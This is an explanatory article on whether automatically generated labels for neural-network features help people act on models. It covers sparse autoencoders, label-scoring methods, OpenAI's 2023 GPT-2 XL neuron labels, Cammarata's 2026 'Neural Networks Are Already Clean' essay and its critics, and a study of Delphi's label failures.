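# Do automatically generated feature labels help people act on neural networks?

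## Feature labels and what it means to act on one

A feature label is a short, plain-language description of what one internal part of a neural network responds to, such as "mentions of lighthouses". Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, can write labels by hand after looking through the inputs that make a part respond. Large models have too many parts for that, so researchers now mostly use language models to write the labels. In July 2024, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2, an early language model, would cost about $1,300 with an open model, compared with around $200,000 with earlier methods.

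Producing labels in bulk is therefore feasible. Acting on a label is harder, and even an accurate one may not enable its reader to do anything new.

### Neurons, activations and sparse autoencoders

A neural network is a stack of layers, each containing many units called neurons. A neuron weights the numbers it receives from the layer below, adds them up and passes on a single number, called its activation. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so every neuron has a new activation at each token. A neuron fires when its activation rises well above zero.

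Few neurons stand for just one concept. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025), an illustrated introduction from Google, explains this by the superposition hypothesis: a model often needs to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts have to share neurons. A neuron that fires on lighthouses, Portuguese verbs and closing brackets has no useful short description.

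The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, give the standard form:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

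Here $x$ is the list of activations from one layer of the model. The encoder multiplies $x$ by a table of learned numbers $W_E$, adds an offset $b_E$ and sets negative results to zero (the ReLU step). This gives $h$, which is longer than $x$. The decoder uses $h$ to compute $\hat{x}$, a reconstruction of $x$. Training minimizes the loss $\mathcal{L}$, which is the squared error of the reconstruction plus a sparsity penalty, the sum of the entries of $h$ multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. Every entry above zero adds to the penalty, so training favors rebuilding $x$ from a few entries and leaving the rest at zero.

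Each entry of $h$ is the activation of one feature. The matching column of $W_D$ is that feature's direction, the pattern the decoder adds to its reconstruction when the feature is active. Hussein and colleagues map a dictionary of 16,384 features for Google's open model Gemma, and some dictionaries have a million.

"Feature" can also refer to a single neuron. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines neurons, directions and SAE features alike as parts of a network that yield a single number for each input. The same labelling methods apply to all three. But unlike a neuron, which is part of the model, an SAE feature is a learned approximation of something in the model, so when its label fails, the problem may be the feature itself.

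### From activating texts to a label

In an invented example, a researcher runs a model and its SAE over 10,000 short passages and records the activation of feature 4117 at every token. The feature fires in 200 of the passages. The top three by activation strength are a keeper's diary, a guide to the coast of Maine and a children's story about a lamp that goes out in a storm. In each passage, the strongest activation falls on "lighthouse" or on the words just after it.

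The researcher takes the ten strongest passages, marks the tokens on which the feature fired, and gives them to the explainer, a language model prompted to name what they have in common. The explainer's answer, "Mentions of lighthouses," becomes the label. In most projects, another model, the scorer, then uses the label to predict where the feature fires in new text, and its success rate becomes the label's score.

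Projects differ mainly in which passages they give the explainer. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) describes the ten highest-activating texts as the standard choice. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, collect ten top examples and five more from across the activation range, each cut to ten tokens on either side of the one where the feature fired. The protocol in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the top ten plus up to five examples from each quarter of the feature's nonzero activations, and takes the test texts from separate articles.

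The choice matters because strong activations are rare. Parkhamchuk and Payne report in *Automating interpretability with agents* that weaker activations make up more than 98% of the total and look much noisier than the top examples. EleutherAI found that explainers shown only top examples wrote narrow labels that didn't capture how the feature behaved over the rest of its range. Feature 4117 has this problem, because its explainer never saw the harbour beacons, runway lights and buoys further down the list.

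### Sensitivity and coverage

Two numbers describe how a label can go wrong. Sensitivity is how often the feature fires on inputs that fit the label. Coverage is how much of the feature's firing the label accounts for. Three possible labels for feature 4117, with invented counts, show how far apart the two can be:

| Label | Passages that fit it (of 10,000) | Fitting passages on which the feature fires | Sensitivity | Coverage (of 200 firing passages) |
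|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of lighthouses | 50 | 48 | 96% | 24% |
| Signals and warnings of any kind | 1,900 | 190 | 10% | 95% |
| Lights that guide ships or aircraft | 210 | 180 | 86% | 90% |

The lighthouse label is correct but leaves out three quarters of what the feature does. The label about signals and warnings covers nearly all the firing, but it also covers 1,710 passages on which the feature doesn't fire. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as a predictor of firing, and call sensitivity "precision" and coverage "recall". Using a neuron that fires on pets, they show that recall alone is not enough to distinguish the right label from the broader "animal", and precision alone is not enough to distinguish it from the narrower "dog".

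A well-known real feature resembles the first row of the table. In 2024 the AI company Anthropic described a feature in its model Claude 3 Sonnet that fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek, among other inputs. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that when this feature fires, the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge. The discussion beneath the post considers hiding activations below about half of the maximum. Weak activations may be more than noise, though, because other parts of the network may combine them across several features. A label that holds only for strong activations doesn't explain those combinations.

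Some papers define sensitivity without any label. Tian and colleagues showed a language model texts that activated a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts made the feature fire. They tested 1,347 features that had scored at least 0.9 out of 1 on an automated test of interpretability. Of these, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. The 82 are only about 6% of the sample, but the sample may lean towards simple features, because Tian and colleagues had already dropped rare features and features that did not fire on shortened versions of their own examples. Poor imitations don't seem to explain the failures. Human judges, who did not know where each text came from, rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from its own examples, compared with 83% of genuine examples. *Active Budget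 Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) uses a narrower test of whether a feature stays active when someone rewords a sentence without changing its meaning.

Low sensitivity may mean that the feature is erratic or that the label is too broad. The cause makes little practical difference to a person who has only the label, because in both cases text that fits the label often fails to activate the feature.

### Five things to do with a label

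Someone who has a label for feature 4117 might try to do any of the following with it.

1. Predict firing: read a passage and judge whether the feature fires on it.
2. Write an activating input: compose a new passage on which the feature fires.
3. Trigger a behaviour: find an input that makes the whole model do something in particular, such as answer a plain question about harbours with an emergency warning.
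4. Steer: raise or lower the feature's activation by hand while the model runs, and get the change in output that the label would lead one to expect.
5. Find a flaw: discover something wrong with the model that nobody had pointed out.

The list runs roughly from easy to hard, and success at one task doesn't guarantee success at the next. The invented counts show that a label can be good for predicting when a feature fires but poor for writing inputs that activate it. Suppose a test mixes passages on which the feature fires with randomly chosen passages on which it doesn't. A scorer that faithfully applies "signals and warnings of any kind" gets 95% of the firing passages right. It also gets about 83% of the silent ones right, because most random text has nothing to do with signals or warnings. But a person who uses the same label to write about a fire drill or a flag at half-mast can expect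 the feature to fire about one time in ten. "Mentions of lighthouses" does badly on the prediction test, where it misses 152 of the 200 firing passages, but text written to fit it activates the feature almost every time.

EleutherAI had a language model write ten texts from each of 300 labels and found that, for a significant fraction of the labels, none of the texts activated the feature. The model's weak writing may be part of the reason, or the labels may have left out context that the feature needs. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a case in which texts written from a label about web development did not activate the feature, because it responded to one programming language, Dart.

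An input that activates a feature may not trigger the associated behaviour, because a model's output depends on many features at once. Feature 4117 may fire strongly without visibly affecting the output. If a passage about a lighthouse does trigger an odd emergency warning, it will also have activated features for the sea, night and storms, any of which could be the cause. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) argues that activations can show what a feature appears to represent, but not how changing it affects the rest of the model. To establish that a feature causes a behaviour, a researcher has to intervene on the feature and measure what changes.

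Steering is that intervention, and the standard label is a poor guide to it because the explainer worked from inputs. Some features are much easier to describe by what they do to the output. Parkhamchuk and Payne put about 15% of the features they examined in this class, from a sample of only 50. EleutherAI found one that fired on function words and punctuation marks with no visible pattern, but made "she", "her" and "herself" more likely as the model's next word. A label written from the activating texts would not have helped anyone who wanted to change how the model uses pronouns. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) bases its method on sorting features by whether they mainly analyse the input or affect the output. Even a label that seems to fit both the input and the output may not fit at every steering strength. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder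 features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) strengthened a feature labelled "AI self-disclaimer" and, at some strengths, got a contemplative philosopher's voice. Across 90 SAEs, Wang and colleagues found only a weak link between how well labels score and how well the features steer.

Finding an unknown flaw differs from the other four tasks because the searcher starts with thousands of labels and no idea which of them matters, whereas someone who steers has already picked a feature. Gaps and mistakes in the dictionary are then a serious problem. *Follow the Features* (2026) identified the four most important features for its purposes and looked them up on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features and their labels. One had no label, and three, including that one, had no recorded activations to check a label against. The only feature with both a label and examples fired on spaces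 before numbers and on the apostrophes in "Let's" and "It's", which did not clearly match its description. Even a correct label may not be enough, since the searcher still has to work out that a feature about guiding lights is related to unwanted emergency warnings.

### Actionable interpretability and the need for a baseline

The position paper *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "actionable" for what separates the later tasks on the list from the earlier ones. It defines interpretability work as actionable when its insights about a model help people decide what to do in pursuit of a goal outside interpretability. Insights can be findings, explanations or methods. Actions are decisions that people make in response to an insight and that "would not have been taken otherwise".

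Actionability varies in concreteness, which is how exactly the work specifies the action, and in validation, which is how much evidence there is that the action helps. A label published with the remark that it could inform safety research is low on both. Both are high when a label leads to a specified change in the model and measurements show that the change fixed a fault and broke nothing else.

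By this standard, predicting when a feature fires and writing inputs that activate it are only preparation for action, because their object is the feature itself, and hardly anyone outside interpretability cares whether a particular feature fires. Triggering a behaviour, steering and finding flaws can serve an outside goal, such as a safer chatbot. Not everyone accepts that labels should have to meet this standard. Orgad and colleagues cite the argument for curiosity-driven research, that nobody can tell in advance which techniques will be useful, and do not dispute it. They ask the field to keep track of usefulness while still pursuing other work. *Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability research, likewise allows that understanding a model may be the goal in itself, but holds that explanations meant to support decisions should connect to those decisions.

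The word "otherwise" in the definition makes a baseline necessary. Suppose 12 of 20 testers who have the labels find the fault in a chatbot, and 12 of another 20 who have only the chatbot find it too. The uplift is then zero, or less than zero if the first group spent an hour reading labels. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports such a null result for tools that read a model's activations, although similar tools did help to uncover behaviours that researchers had planted.

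Orgad and colleagues complain that the field has been "grading on a curve" by comparing interpretability methods only with one another. They want comparisons with whatever a practitioner would try first, usually a better prompt or some fine-tuning (further training on examples of the desired behaviour). If a careful prompt makes a model refuse harmful requests as reliably as steering does, the label used for the steering hasn't helped anyone.

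The right comparison depends on the task, and a lenient one can make a label look more useful than it is. A random passage makes feature 4117 fire 2% of the time, so people given almost any sensible label will write activating inputs far more often than chance. A stricter test would compare them with people who see the ten passages that the explainer saw, but not the label. If those people do just as well, the label saves a few minutes of reading but adds no information that people could not have found in the passages.

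## GPT-2 XL's neurons, labelled in 2023 and reassessed in 2026

Much of the later work on automatic labels builds on a project that OpenAI published in May 2023. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4, then the company's strongest model, to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. People who cite the project often say that it made sense of only 1.7% of the neurons. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, one of the project's initiators, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the interpretability startup Goodfire. He estimated that about 70% of GPT-2 XL's neurons have one main meaning, as do about 90% of the neurons in a newer and larger model.

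The 2023 figure of 1.7% comes from grading labels, while the 2026 figures, including the 90%, come from classifying neurons, so they can't be compared directly.

### How GPT-4 wrote and graded the labels

OpenAI ran the same three steps on every neuron. In the first, as Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe it in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, the explainer wrote a label from text marked with the neuron's activation on each token. In the second step GPT-4 simulated the neuron. It received the label and a text, but no activations, and guessed token by token how strongly the neuron would fire on a scale from 0 to 10. The third step compared the guesses with the real activations. The label's score is the correlation between the two lists:

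$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(s_i - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2 \, \sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the true activation on token $i$, $s_i$ is the simulated one, and $\bar a$ and $\bar s$ are the averages of the two lists. A score of 1 means the two lists rise and fall in exact proportion, and a score of 0 means they have no linear relation. The score depends only on the pattern, so halving every simulated number leaves it unchanged. This is sensible because nobody could tell from the label "mentions of lighthouses" whether the activation will be 3 or 30.

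Suppose a neuron's true activations on a five-token text are 0, 0, 8, 0, 2, and GPT-4, working from the label, simulates 0, 0, 10, 0, 0. Both lists average 2. The products of the deviations add up to 60, and the squared deviations add up to 48 for the true list and 80 for the simulated one. The score is 60 divided by the square root of 48 × 80, or about 0.97, even though the label has missed one of the two firings. Two other invented simulations of the same neuron show what the score rewards:

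| Simulated activations (true: 0, 0, 8, 0, 2) | Firings the simulation catches | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 10, 0, 0 | The strong one | 0.97 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 | The weak one | 0 |
| 0, 5, 10, 0, 5 | Both, with one false alarm | 0.86 |

A label gets a nearly perfect score for predicting only the strong firing and zero for predicting only the weak one. A label that predicts both but adds a false alarm scores lower than one that misses half the firings. So a high score mostly means that the label fits the strongest activations. That is an achievement, but nearly all the activations in the features that Parkhamchuk and Payne examined are weaker, and someone who relied on a label that scored 0.97 could be wrong about most of them.

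The procedure was also slow and expensive, because GPT-4 had to predict the neuron's activation on every token. EleutherAI later made scoring cheaper with yes-or-no tests called detection and fuzzing.

### What the 1.7% counts

OpenAI wrote in its summary of the project, published under the same title, that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly. Over 1,000 neurons, about a third of one percent of the total, had labels that scored at least 0.8. The often-quoted 1.7%, or roughly 5,200 neurons, counts labels that scored above 0.7. At a correlation of 0.7, the simulated activations account for about half of the variation in the true ones, since 0.7 squared is 0.49. The 0.7 cut-off is arbitrary, and raising it to 0.8 cuts the share of neurons about fivefold.

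A neuron that scores below the threshold may still be comprehensible. GPT-4 had to find the pattern and then apply the label to a text, and it could fail at either step on a neuron that a person would find easy. OpenAI reported that people still wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did, and that average scores rose with more capable explainers. Scores also rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples to its own label and then revised the label based on the neuron's activations.

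The scores depended partly on the network under study. The technique worked poorly on larger models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain. Scores improved when a model was trained with a different activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's weighted sum into its activation. The 1.7% figure therefore measures how one explainer and one simulator performed on one network in 2023. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) misreads this result about GPT-4's labels as a finding about the neurons themselves, reporting that the project judged only about 2% of them readable.

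The high scores also need caution. OpenAI found most of the well-explained neurons "not very interesting", and GPT-4 failed to explain many neurons that the researchers did find interesting. Leo Gao, a member of the team, noticed that the explanations were too broad, like the invented label "signals and warnings of any kind". OpenAI also warned that even a high-scoring label could do very badly on text unlike the text used to produce it, because a label only describes a correlation between texts and activations.

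The labels also didn't describe how a neuron affects the rest of the model. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. The label "full stops" would fit whether the neuron makes the next word more likely to start with a capital letter or helps the model keep count of sentences.

### Two harder tests of the best labels

Four months after OpenAI released the GPT-4 labels, Huang and colleagues checked them in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). They devised one test of when a neuron fires and another of what it causes.

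The observational test applies the label literally. If a neuron represents a concept, it should fire on all texts that refer to the concept, and only on those. In the terms used here, "all" requires perfect sensitivity and "only" requires perfect coverage. The second, weak firing in the five-token example barely lowers the simulation score, but it counts as an error under this test.

For the intervention test, Huang and colleagues read the label as a claim that the neuron is a causal mediator of the concept, meaning that changing the neuron's activation should change what the model does with the concept. Suppose a neuron is labelled "French cities". A researcher runs the model on "Rome is a city in", where the likely next word is "Italy", but replaces the neuron's activation with its activation on "Paris is a city in". If the label is causally correct, "France" should become more likely.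 If the model still predicts "Italy" exactly as before, the neuron merely tends to be active when French cities come up.

Even the most confident of GPT-4's labels had high error rates, and Huang and colleagues found little or no evidence that the neurons had the causal role their labels implied. Simulation scoring had rated these labels as good, so the result is evidence about the scoring method as much as about GPT-4.

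How much these results count against the labels depends on the test. "All and only" is a harsh standard, and a label that fails it may still be a decent guide. "Lights that guide ships or aircraft", the best of the three invented labels for feature 4117, would also fail it. The causal result is harder to dismiss, but the problem may lie more with neurons than with labels. If a model spreads a concept over hundreds of neurons, changing one of them will hardly affect the output, however accurate its label. Huang and colleagues questioned whether neurons are the best level of analysis. For someone hoping to change a model's behaviour, though, the cause matters little, since adjusting the labelled neuron would not have had the effect they expected from its label.

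### Polysemanticity

The standard explanation for the poor labels was that neurons are polysemantic, meaning a single neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. For instance, one neuron in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, distinguishes two ideas that researchers often treat as the same. Polysemanticity is the observation that a neuron responds to more than one concept, which neuroscientists were already discussing for biological neurons in the 1960s. Superposition, the sharing of neurons that is supposed to happen when a network has too few of them, is one possible cause. Polysemanticity can also arise without superposition. Suppose that in a network with two neurons, "cat" raises the activation of both, while "car" raises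 one and lowers the other. Each neuron responds to both concepts, even though the network has as many neurons as concepts.

Labelling SAE features makes sense if superposition has put unrelated concepts into the same neurons. But if the neurons represent fewer unrelated concepts than they appear to, researchers can label them directly and avoid the errors that an SAE introduces.

Cammarata now holds that the neurons are cleaner than they look, and that he and others misread the classic evidence. His main example is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, Google's 2014 image-recognition network. A paper he co-wrote in 2020 presented it as a clear example of mixed concepts, because it fired on both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. When he looked again at a grid of images he had seen hundreds of times, he asked what one thing they might have in common, and saw a V shape. According to HeadTopics' *New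 AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* (2026), the neuron also fires on the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it. The Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) adds that it does not fire on the face of a dobermann or a snail's shell.

These extra cases are the best evidence for the new reading. Someone with the label "V shapes" would have a reason to try a pool table, unlike someone with the label "cats and the fronts of cars", and would expect a round shell not to activate the neuron. Unifying descriptions are easy to find after the fact, but one that also fits objects nobody had in mind has strong evidence behind it.

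When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata reports that with later architectural improvements, designed to help deep layers learn, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer become easy to interpret, without any change to the model's size or training data. If a shortage of neurons had caused the original problem, a network of the same size trained on the same images should have had it too. He blames the old architecture, which made the later layers overflow, and weak tools, which made those layers look less interpretable than they were.

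### Recursive generalization

Many neurons still seem to have several meanings when examined with better tools. Cammarata's main explanation is a pattern he calls recursive generalization. As a neuron develops, it comes to detect extensions of what it already detects, and then extensions of those. In his example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the neuron polysemantic.

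Recursive generalization and superposition are close to opposites. A network that generalizes puts similar things together, while under superposition it puts unrelated things together because they rarely occur at the same time and so seldom interfere. If things share a neuron because they are alike, a labeller can name the similarity, but if they are unrelated, the labeller can only list them.

Some neurons that seem to respond to an arbitrary mixture of text turn out to follow one pattern. In one frontier language model, Cammarata found a neuron that fired mostly on "pr", but also on strings of Base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits) and on some Bengali. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but when he decoded the strings, they contained "pr" words, and the Bengali fit the same pattern once he translated it. An explainer that failed to decode the strings would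 have listed the scripts and missed the connection.

The idea's weakness is that a patient observer can connect almost any two concepts through a few intermediate ones. The "iy" neuron is convincing because its offshoots appeared one after another, each from the last. When someone sees only a neuron's finished state, a plausible chain is much weaker evidence. A blind comparison would help. Judges could rate how closely related pairs of meanings are, without knowing which pairs came from the same neuron and which from different ones. If recursive generalization is the rule, the pairs from the same neuron should look clearly more closely related.

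### The 2026 audits

Cammarata's figure of about 70% for GPT-2 XL comes from a random sample of 500 neurons, which he examined using modern AI tools. The higher figure comes from preliminary audits of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B. These audits count neuron poles, which are the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation. In many modern models a neuron's activation can be far below zero as well as far above it, and the inputs that push it down may have little to do with those that push it up.

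The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results. Roughly 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

A pole thus counts as having one job if an auditor can name a main job and considers anything else it does minor and related. Cammarata advises treating a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, since the network treats the meanings as similar. He also suggests describing a neuron without groups of nouns, so that "cats and cars" becomes "V shapes". These habits probably lead to better descriptions, but they rely heavily on the auditor to judge when a secondary job is minor and when two jobs are related.

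Neurons for feelings and social cues are among the most common that Cammarata has found. One tracks the righteousness a shopper feels when a cheap product outperforms the expensive version. This description is much harder to check than "V shapes", because two readers could easily disagree about whether a product review expresses righteousness or relief, and so about whether the neuron's behaviour fits the description.

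A technical companion paper is supposed to give more detail, including the results for Kimi K3, but it had not yet appeared when IBTimes UK covered the essay in October. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

*NeuronScope* (January 2026) shows how much such counts depend on the method. It describes a system in which language-model agents break a neuron's behaviour into small conditions that experiments could refute, then group similar conditions into clusters. In one layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the system produced about five clusters per neuron before its refinement step. One example neuron splits into one cluster for causation and one for prepositions.

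Five clusters and one main function may be compatible descriptions of the same neuron. A system built to separate meanings will report several, while an auditor looking for what those meanings share will often report one. Choosing between the descriptions would require testing which better predicts the neuron's activation on new text.

### From 1.7% to 70% and 90%

Mowshowitz, who is broadly impressed by the essay, points out that nobody has shown an apples-to-apples jump from 1.7% to 90%. The three figures differ in most of the ways that matter:

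| Model and year | Units examined | What counted as success | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | All 307,200 neurons | GPT-4's label scored above 0.7 in simulation | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | 500 randomly sampled neurons | The neuron has one main meaning | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles | The pole has one main job, often with small offshoots | Roughly 90% |

The 1.7% and 70% figures describe the same model, but they come from different tests. In 2023 a neuron passed only if GPT-4 could write a label from which GPT-4 could then reconstruct the activations fairly well. In 2026 it passed if it had one main meaning. A neuron that fires on "pr" in several scripts might well fail the first test, because GPT-4 missed the pattern, and pass the second. The small sample is not a major problem, since the margin of error for 70% of 500 neurons is about four percentage points each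 way.

The 90% figure comes from a different model and counts poles, the two sides of a neuron, instead of whole neurons. Counting poles is reasonable if the two sides work separately, but it makes success easier. A neuron with large positive activations on cats and large negative activations on tax law would count as two poles with one meaning each, instead of one neuron with two unrelated meanings.

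Both measures are lenient about weak activations. Simulation scoring gives them little weight, and Mowshowitz describes Cammarata's central claim as one about a main concept "perhaps with small offshoots and some use of low-level activations". Both figures can therefore be high even when much of a neuron's ordinary, moderate firing is unexplained.

A fair comparison would not be difficult. Researchers could use today's models to write new labels for GPT-2 XL's neurons, then score them with the 2023 simulation test and the same cut-off of 0.7. If the share that passed rose from 1.7% to near 70%, that would be strong evidence that GPT-4's limitations caused most of the failures. If it stayed low, that would show that a neuron can have one main meaning and still have a label that predicts its activations poorly.

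### The dispute over the essay

Reactions to the essay split roughly by profession. Roon, the pseudonym of an OpenAI employee, thought it might come to be seen as a major moment in scientific history. Mowshowitz quotes Evžen Wybitul as saying that much of the euphoria came from OpenAI staff outside interpretability, while interpretability researchers were calling the work "fine". Mowshowitz himself considers it an important update on how language models work, but not a sign that interpretability will soon be solved.

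Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability" (quoted in IBTimes UK). He thinks Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since a neuron for "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself" has one meaning or three depending on how one counts. But the count matters to anyone who uses the label, because a person who reads only "the letters iy" will not expect the neuron to fire on "do it yourself".

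Nanda also doubts that researchers can guarantee a full picture of what a neuron does, though he accepts that they may make sense of some of it, Hindustan Times reports. In a deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that represents socks. Someone who wants to rule out dangerous behaviour has to consider rare combinations and minor functions, which an audit of a neuron's main function misses. Knowing the main function may be enough for more modest purposes, such as finding out why a model keeps misreading a certain kind of sentence.

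The essay partly answers this. Cammarata argues that each explained neuron makes its neighbours easier to understand, as in a jigsaw puzzle, because it limits what they can be doing. Larger models also learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognize. He concludes that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts one cares about. A concept like "deception" probably has a finer structure that researchers will see only once they have mapped what surrounds it. If he is right, the sock problem will shrink as researchers map more of the network. But that map doesn't exist yet, and he calls the strongest form of his argument highly speculative.

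Cammarata also published a follow-up after the first round of online discussion, and he revised the essay on 30 October. According to HeadTopics, he clarified in the revision that neuron 4e:55 still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as the feature they share. This claim is more careful than calling the neuron simply a V detector, and it partly supports critics who think that "one meaning" goes too far.

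Other critics went further than Nanda. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Potts co-authored the 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, so he had already seen confident labels fail. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on alignment theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. His figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be true, because knowing the main job of most neurons doesn't explain how they work together to produce a model's output.

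### People as authors and judges of labels

The 2023 project tested the first of the five uses for a label, predicting when the neuron fires, and GPT-4 made the predictions. Bills and colleagues hired contractors to write explanations, as a baseline for GPT-4's, and to evaluate explanations. The team also built "neuron puzzles" and had a person attempt them for comparison. In the main experiments, people wrote or judged labels, and neither task shows that a label lets its reader do something new.

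The project did partly test effects through ablation experiments, in which researchers remove or replace a neuron's activation and observe how the model changes. The team also investigated how well such effects could be understood and predicted. This work is closer to steering a model than to reading labels, and it did not test whether a label helps a person do a task. OpenAI hoped the method would eventually help detect safety problems before and after a model's release, but said it had a long way to go before it could reveal behaviours such as dishonesty.

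Cammarata's percentages count neurons and poles, so they don't measure anyone's success with a label either. His V-shape example could easily be turned into a test that does. One group of people would collect images to fit the label "cats and the fronts of cars", a second would collect images of "V shapes", and a third would get no label, only the grid of images that Cammarata looked at. The experimenters would then count how often each group's images made the neuron fire. The third group matters most because it would show how well people do without a label. Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that he spotted the V in about five seconds, but he had already studied the model for thousands of hours. The label would save people only a few seconds if most of them could spot the V that quickly, but it would be very valuable if they needed thousands of hours of study first.

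## Machine scores and expert judgement on sparse autoencoder labels

EleutherAI developed detection and fuzzing as alternatives to simulation scoring that need less compute. Both are part of Delphi, its open-source library for writing and grading labels. Parkhamchuk and Payne call Delphi the current standard for labelling SAE features. They also found that its scores can conflict with expert judgement. When human experts labelled the same features as Delphi, the experts' labels scored far worse.

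### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, treat a label as a classifier that separates texts on which the feature fires from texts on which it doesn't. They care less about how strongly it fires, because an SAE feature is inactive on almost all text and knowing whether it fires accounts for most of the variation in its activation.

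For detection, Delphi mixes texts that activate the feature with texts that don't. In the paper's experiments, each feature had 100 texts of each kind, with the activating texts drawn equally from ten bands of activation strength. The scorer is given the label and five texts at a time, and returns a 1 for each text it judges to fit the label and a 0 for each of the others. It doesn't have to identify the token that activated the feature.

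Fuzzing tests whether a label fits specific tokens. Delphi marks some tokens in each text, and the scorer judges whether every marked token is an instance of the label. For the label "mentions of lighthouses", the scorer should accept a mark on "lighthouse" and reject one on "the keeper's dog".

Researchers often report either score as balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of firing texts that the scorer accepts and the share of silent texts that it rejects. Guessing gets 50%. In experiments by Paulo and colleagues, random labels had a median score of 51%, while Delphi's labels had medians of about 74% on detection and 76% on fuzzing.

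Even a simple label leaves some cases unclear. Delphi's instructions to the scorer include worked examples for a label about American football positions, "specifically the tight end position". A text about a defensive end counts as not fitting the label in the detection example, but a mark on "end" in "Defensive end" counts as correct in the fuzzing example.

The two scores can also disagree. A label about verbs that link a subject to additional information scored 90% on fuzzing and 43% on detection. The scorer recognized the right verbs once Delphi had marked them, but the label was too vague for it to pick out the right texts. People's ratings of labels agree only partly with either score. Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 labels on a four-point scale for how well they described the activations in particular texts. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing and 0.59 with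 detection, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

A label's score depends heavily on which example texts the explainer is given, and no single choice suits every feature. Given the strongest examples of one feature, the explainer wrote a label about buffers that separate or protect things, which scored 74% on detection. Given examples from the whole activation range, it added "buff" and the television character Buffy to the label, and the score rose to 93%. For another feature, the strongest examples led to a label about food and leftovers that scored 89%, while examples from the whole range led to a confused label about prepositions and articles that scored 54%.

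### Nineteen failures in fifty labels

Parkhamchuk and Payne did their study in autumn 2025 as part of SPAR, a mentoring programme for research on AI alignment. To find out where Delphi's labels go wrong, they began by comparing its labels for the first 50 features of one SAE, trained on layer 20 of Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B, with human-written ones. They considered a label good if it accounted for most of the feature's activations, was one or two short sentences long, held up on edge cases and weak activations, had clear boundaries, and mentioned any clear effect on the model's output. Nineteen of Delphi's labels, or 38%, failed at least one of these criteria.

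| Type of failure | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | A list of tokens that missed a pattern involving paragraph breaks |
| Input pattern given for a feature that is mainly about output | 7 | No mention that the feature anticipates a word related to applications |
| Factually wrong | 2 | "Short substrings", for a feature that fires on tokens ending in "u" |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | 89 words about days and time ranges, where 14 were enough |

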